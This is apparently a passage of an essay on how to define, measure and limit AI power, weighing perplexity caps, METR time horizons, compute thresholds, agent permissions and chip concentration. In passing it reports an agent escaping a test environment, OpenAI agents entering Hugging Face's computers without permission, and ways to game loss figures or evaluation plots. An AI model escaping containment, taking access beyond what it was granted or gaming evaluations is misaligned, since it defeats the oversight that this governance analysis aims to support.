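The stranded engineer shows the problem with assuming that people use their position perfectly. If the island has sand, ore and wood, a perfect planner could in principle turn them into a radio, so by the definition of POWER every castaway has the power to call for help. In practice, the engineer might manage it in ten years and most people never would. If we measure power by what each castaway can actually achieve, she has more than the others, entirely because of her ability. But she has power over nobody, and one person with a boat could change her prospects more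 than all her knowledge could.

**The head of state** is the case that suits Patel best. If an ordinary citizen took the president's job tomorrow, officials would mostly obey the citizen, and the former president could no longer command anyone, so most of the power evidently belongs to the office. Dahl's measure still needs care here, because a president who orders what the generals were going to do anyway shows no more power than Dahl did on his street corner. Only orders that people would rather not follow are evidence of power. The measurement can also go out of date overnight, as in a coup, because obedience depends on what people expect from one another.

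**The recommendation algorithm** can be switched off for some viewers, so the company can measure its power over a particular choice by comparing them with the rest. If 12 per cent of people watch a cookery video when the algorithm recommends it and 2 per cent find it by themselves, its power over that choice is 10 percentage points. But suppose a year of recommendations gives someone a passion for cookery. She now looks for the videos herself, so switching off the algorithm makes little difference. Dahl's measure would show its power falling, even though its influence has deepened and now shapes what she wants. This is Lukes's third dimension of power, and to detect it the company would have to compare her with people who never had the recommendations.

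It is also unclear who holds this power. In *The Digital Gorilla*, Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026) argue that some AI systems have become actors in society alongside people, states and businesses. They list five kinds of power that pass between these actors: economic, epistemic, narrative, authoritative and physical. The list is a helpful reminder that a system with no money or weapons can still influence what people believe. But calling the algorithm an actor can obscure the role of the company that runs it. If the company's engineers can change the algorithm tomorrow to favour news over cookery, the power is still largely the company's. The company has less power than it appears to if nobody can change the algorithm's target without ruining the business, but the algorithm hasn't necessarily gained that power.

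Dahl's definition fails in the bakery market because the definition requires someone who commands. Suppose there are ten bakeries, and every owner would like to raise wages by a tenth. A bakery that did so alone would have to charge more and would lose its customers, but if all ten did it, all ten would survive. Each owner has very little power to raise wages, and none is forcing the others to keep wages low.

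Lukes would ask whether anyone could have acted differently. No single bakery could, but the ten together could, and so could a government. So the owners seem to have a collective power they aren't using, while the market reduces what each can do alone. This describes gradual disempowerment without assuming a hidden ruler. Researchers could also measure how many choices each participant could make and still stay in business. If that number fell for everyone, people would be losing power even though nobody was gaining it.

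### Whether cognition can be left out

POWER can also show how position and competence combine. Suppose again that each outcome's value is a random number between 0 and 1. The table compares someone who picks blindly, someone who notices only three of the options and takes the best of them, and someone who sees them all.

| Options available | Picks blindly | Notices three at most | Sees them all |
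|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 9 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| 99 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.99 |

Someone who picks blindly gains nothing from a better position, and better judgement doesn't help when there is only one option. Since neither can replace the other, we can't meaningfully say what share of the 0.99 comes from intelligence.

Great intelligence adds little in the table, where seeing all 99 options is only about a third better than seeing three, because of the assumption that rewards can never exceed 1. If each outcome were instead usually worth 1 but had a one in a hundred chance of being worth 1,000, someone who noticed three options could expect about 31, and someone who saw all 99 could expect about 631. A measure of position therefore also contains an assumption about the returns to intelligence.

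Dahl defined power without mentioning cognition, and there is no reason to add it. Doing so would make clever people powerful by definition. But an explanation of how anyone gains power, keeps it or uses it well will need to include cognition, because even a policeman directing traffic has to know which way to send it.

But the cognition doesn't have to belong to the person with the power. A president has advisers, and a company's owners have engineers. Prices in the bakery market reflect the judgement of thousands of customers, most of whom never think about the market as a whole. A mediocre ruler with good advisers may do better than a brilliant one who ignores them. A holder of power needs access to enough good judgement and the sense to use it.

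An account of power can therefore reduce the role of intelligence but not remove it, and how far it can reduce it depends on who has access to that intelligence. If everyone can rent equally good AI, people will notice much the same options, and differences in power between them will come mainly from their position. If one AI can find valuable options that nobody else can find, even with AI help, its intelligence could matter more than anything its opponents own, provided it also has the means to act on them.

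## What each view says to measure and limit

On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, the chief executive and president of OpenAI, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they write that AI should give people more power and leave them in control, and that this is a reason both to build AI and to limit its ability. They worry about people losing power, but they propose to limit AI's intelligence. Whether that is the right thing to limit depends on where an AI's power would come from.

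The limits would loosen as safety methods improved and people became more capable, and a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the proposal doesn't specify the first limit, who would check that companies obeyed it, or what would happen if one didn't. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Downes (2026) calls the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is a little harsh, because a limit that will move later can still stop a model today, but only once someone has chosen a number for it.

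### Perplexity

OpenAI has suggested using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had made the case for this measure a week earlier in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). He argues that most AI techniques only harness an intelligence that comes from one simple process, called pretraining, in which a model learns to predict an enormous amount of text.

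To measure perplexity, testers take text the model hasn't seen and record the probability it gives to each token (a word or part of a word) that actually comes next. If these probabilities are p₁, p₂ and so on up to pₙ, then

perplexity = 1 / (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

A model that gives each correct next token a probability of 1/4 has a perplexity of 4, the same as guessing among four equally likely tokens. Better models have lower perplexity. Researchers often use the logarithm of perplexity instead, which they call pretraining loss.

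Companies can't directly compare their figures, because their models divide text differently. Suppose one model splits "sunflower" into two tokens and gives each a probability of 1/4, while another treats it as a single token and gives it 1/16. They predict the word equally well, but the first has a perplexity of 4 and the second 16. Testers could solve this by measuring every model's loss per character on the same text.

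Interpreting a given perplexity is harder. Language models surpassed people at predicting the next token years ago, so human performance is not a useful baseline for measuring how far ahead AI is. Yudkowsky, quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), remarks that nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which perplexity. A company that accepted a limit on perplexity would therefore not know which abilities it was giving up.

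### Kaplan's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomes the idea of shared measures and publishes Anthropic's own loss figures, but gives three reasons why loss would be a poor basis for a limit.

Perplexity misses much of what makes models capable because it describes a model after pretraining, before companies use reinforcement learning to teach it to solve problems and write code. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on Anthropic's reply, reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal index of capability. It also reports that GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137 to o3's 149. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

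According to an online note called *Epoch AI*, most of the hundreds of tests combined in the index are internal to Anthropic, so outsiders can't reproduce its scores. Brock (2026) makes a more basic objection in *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity*, arguing that nobody has shown that intelligence comes in amounts at all. The two measures here rank the same models in opposite orders, but that doesn't prove him right, because one of them describes a half-finished product.

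OpenAI's history supports Kaplan's first point. Don't Worry About the Vase notes that pretraining differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. If companies had agreed in 2023 not to improve on GPT-4's perplexity, OpenAI could still have made most of the progress of those years. Pretraining has improved a lot since GPT-5.2, so a limit would probably restrain companies more now.

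Kaplan's second objection is that companies could cheat by making a model's loss look worse without making the model weaker. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the example of a model that never writes the letter Z. It could be extremely capable, but its perplexity would be infinite because it would give the correct token a probability of zero whenever that token contained a Z. A subtler cheat would also work. If a model gives every correct token a probability of 1/4, its perplexity is 4. Lowering that probability to 10⁻³⁰ for one token in every 100 would raise the perplexity to about 7.9. Larsen and colleagues think auditors could catch crude tricks by inspecting the training data and methods, but that it may sometimes be unclear what counts as cheating.

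The third objection is that companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to give models goals that nobody intended. 凤凰网 reports that Anthropic uses thousands of environments for this training and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents.

Larsen and colleagues at the AI Futures Project add that today's pretrained models may already be good enough for reinforcement learning to turn one into a superhuman AI researcher, which could then build smarter systems despite the limit. Companies would also keep discovering better training methods they weren't allowed to use, so capability could jump when someone relaxed or broke the rule. They still support a limit, provided a reasonable third party enforces it, because even a temporary delay is useful and companies could improve the rule later.

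Kaplan would also track the finished model's overall ability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. The last matters most to anyone who expects an intelligence explosion, but it is hard to check. A METR study suggested that AI might be doubling the pace of progress at Anthropic, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR discloses in the study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), that Anthropic removed most of the evidence its researchers had found most informative. Anthropic's stated reason, to avoid helping other developers, is sensible, but a rule based on such a figure would need an inspector who could see all the evidence.

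Kaplan thinks these measures could support Amodei's proposal that a company wait a while after training a new model before using its most advanced internal models to develop stronger AI. This delay would restrict what a model may do without changing its ability, so it is closer to the institutional view than a limit on perplexity is.

### What a perfect measure of ability would miss

OpenAI and Anthropic are arguing about how to measure ability. Even if they found a perfect measure and every company obeyed a limit based on it, a model could still gain power without its score changing. A company could go from running 10,000 instances of its best model to running 10 million, move them to chips that ran a hundred times as fast, or let them sign contracts. A government could put the same model in charge of its police.

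Limiting an AI's ability makes the most sense on the individual view, since it would directly restrain a single mind that could outthink everyone. It would also offer some protection on the other views, because less capable copies make worse soldiers, officials and employees. But anyone who expects power to come from numbers, authority or competition also needs to measure those.

### Time horizons

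METR measures AI agents' ability by the length of the tasks they can complete. It times people on the same tasks to gauge how hard each one is. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's time horizon as the length of task it has a 50 per cent chance of completing. A model that completes most half-hour tasks, half of two-hour tasks and very few day-long tasks has a horizon of about two hours. METR (2026) describes the horizon as the amount of human labour the AI can replace. It isn't the length of time the AI can work alone, and the AI may need only a few minutes to do a two-hour task.

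Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, estimate that the horizons of public models, meaning the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, reach up to 27 hours and double about every 3.6 months. But few people would give important work to an employee who succeeded only half the time. If the odds of success halve whenever a task gets twice as long, a model with a 16-hour horizon succeeds 80 per cent of the time on four-hour tasks, but 99 per cent of the time only on tasks of about ten minutes.

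Time horizons would give some warning of an AI that could carry out a long plan alone, and of firms that could replace skilled staff. They are less informative about judgement. Newsroom America reports that when METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the evaluations useful, and that the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. *How to game the METR plot* points out that the topics of the tasks are public, so a company could raise its models' time horizons by training for those topics, perhaps without meaning to.

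A model's time horizon also doesn't reflect whether it has a company credit card or internet access, or how many copies of it are running.

### Computing power and reach

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Regulators can estimate how many operations a model will need before it is finished. Developers of models above the threshold have extra duties, such as assessing the model's risks and reporting serious incidents.

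Training computation is a rough guide to a model's ability, and it becomes less reliable as training methods improve. California's 2025 law on advanced AI sets a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. According to ifeng (凤凰网), most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 were trained with fewer, including some among the most capable in the world. A fixed threshold can therefore miss the models it was meant to cover, while still catching a large, inefficient model that poses little danger.

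The AI Act also lets the European Commission designate a model that falls below the threshold. The criteria include the model's autonomy, the tools it can use and its number of registered users. The Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the EU market once at least 10,000 registered businesses in the EU can use it.

These criteria could catch threats that have little to do with exceptional ability. Suppose 10,000 employers screen job applicants with the same cheap model. If it wrongly rejects people with career gaps, they will struggle to find work anywhere, even though no employer intended this and the model is no more capable than a junior recruiter. Counting the model's users would at least draw attention to it.

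But the count gives a business that uses AI to write lunch menus the same weight as one that uses it to approve loans. It would also leave out a model that a developer used only internally, which is where an intelligence explosion would probably begin. A model that ran a country's air defences might have only one registered user, and the Act exempts purely military systems anyway.

### Permissions and spending

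On the institutional view, the most direct measure is what organisations allow their agents to do. An inspector could ask which accounts an agent can use, how much it can spend, which of its actions are irreversible, and who can withdraw its access. The inspector would then be able to identify a moderately capable AI with too much authority, which tests of ability would miss.

Inspectors would have to add up the permissions of all the copies. A thousand agents, each with a seemingly harmless limit of £500 a day, can together spend £500,000 a day. Inspectors would also need to know how many more copies an agent can start and whether the copies can communicate.

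A list of permissions doesn't include access that an agent takes for itself. Nobody had given OpenAI's agents permission to enter Hugging Face's computers, for example, so the list would have shown nothing wrong. It also leaves out influence through advice, as when a minister approves everything an AI recommends. One way to detect this would be to slip bad recommendations in among the real ones. If the minister approved 19 out of 20 bad recommendations, requiring the minister's approval would provide very little protection.

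### Who controls the computers

The number of copies anyone can run depends on their computing power, so tracking who controls the chips gives a rough upper limit on the size of each company's or government's AI workforce. In another essay, OpenAI treats concentration as a danger in its own right and says that "no single actor, or small set of actors" should be able to dominate the rest.

Economists measure concentration by squaring each firm's share of a market and adding the results. If five companies each have a fifth of the world's AI chips, the total is 5 × 0.2², or 0.2. If one has 60 per cent and the other four have 10 per cent each, the total is 0.4. Dividing 1 by the total gives the number of equal-sized companies that would produce the same concentration, which is 5 in the first case and 2.5 in the second.

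A sharp fall in that number could mean someone is gaining a decisive strategic advantage or the means to stage a coup. But five companies with equal shares of the chips may all run the same model. The equivalent number is then 5 for chips and 1 for models, and whoever trained the model may have more influence than any of the chips' owners. Spreading chips evenly also wouldn't prevent gradual disempowerment, because competition can push all the companies to replace their staff with AI.

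### Whether people still have influence

Gradual disempowerment calls for measuring people and institutions. One measure is the share of government revenue that comes from wages. In the earlier example of a country that automates most of its work, this share falls from 71 per cent to 42 per cent and then to 10 per cent. Another is how long an institution could operate without AI. A hospital could test this by switching off its AI for a day and seeing which jobs the staff could no longer do.

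AI companies could measure how much influence people have over the companies' research. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) argues that the share of development work done by AI deserves at least as much attention as the usual scores. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI said in September that people still set its research priorities and decided which results to pursue. By then, each researcher was running more experiments than at any time since the company began counting in January 2025. People can keep the right to make every important decision and still have less time to think about each one, so it would help to know how often they reject the AI's suggestions.

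These measures could reveal a slow loss of influence that no test of an AI model would detect, but they would give little or no warning of a sudden takeover. Some might also be falsely reassuring. If wages rise until automation is nearly complete, as they do in some economic models, the share of tax revenue that comes from wages could look healthy until shortly before it collapsed. Formal measures of power are not yet better, because someone still has to decide which human choices matter.

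The table shows how four different changes would affect the measures, if nothing else changed.

| What changes | Perplexity | Time horizon | Permissions and spending | Concentration of chips | Human influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A company trains a more capable model but doesn't use it yet | Often falls | Rises | Same | Same | Same |
| One company buys chips to run a thousand times as many copies | Same | Same | Rise, if someone adds up the copies | Rises | Same at first |
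| A tax office lets its AI empty people's bank accounts | Same | Same | Rise | Same | Falls |
| Every insurer replaces its staff with AI | Same | Same | Rise | Roughly the same | Falls |

### The case for limiting ability anyway

Only the first two measures in the table would change before anyone used the new model, which is a strong argument for limiting ability. A company can decide not to train a model, but it may be unable to recall one after thieves have copied its weights. The other measures mostly show a problem once an organisation has started to depend on AI, when taking away the AI's permissions may already be difficult.

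A limit on ability also has to bind far fewer people, because only a handful of companies can train the most capable models, while millions of businesses and individuals decide what their agents may do. The companies have a reason to want a shared rule, too. Constantin reports that OpenAI paused work on its most capable models in September after an agent escaped from a test environment, and that OpenAI describes the competitive disadvantage as real. It would have lost less ground if its rivals had been under the same rule.

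Limits on ability also make limits on permissions easier to enforce. A spending cap works only while the agent can't find a flaw in the software that applies it, and a very capable agent is more likely to find one. So even someone who thinks power comes mainly from authority has a reason to slow the growth of ability, at least until the systems that control that authority are more secure.

This case depends on there being few developers. As training methods improve, more companies will be able to afford to train a system of any given ability. An agreement among today's leading developers would then not be enough, and regulators would also have to find and inspect many smaller ones.
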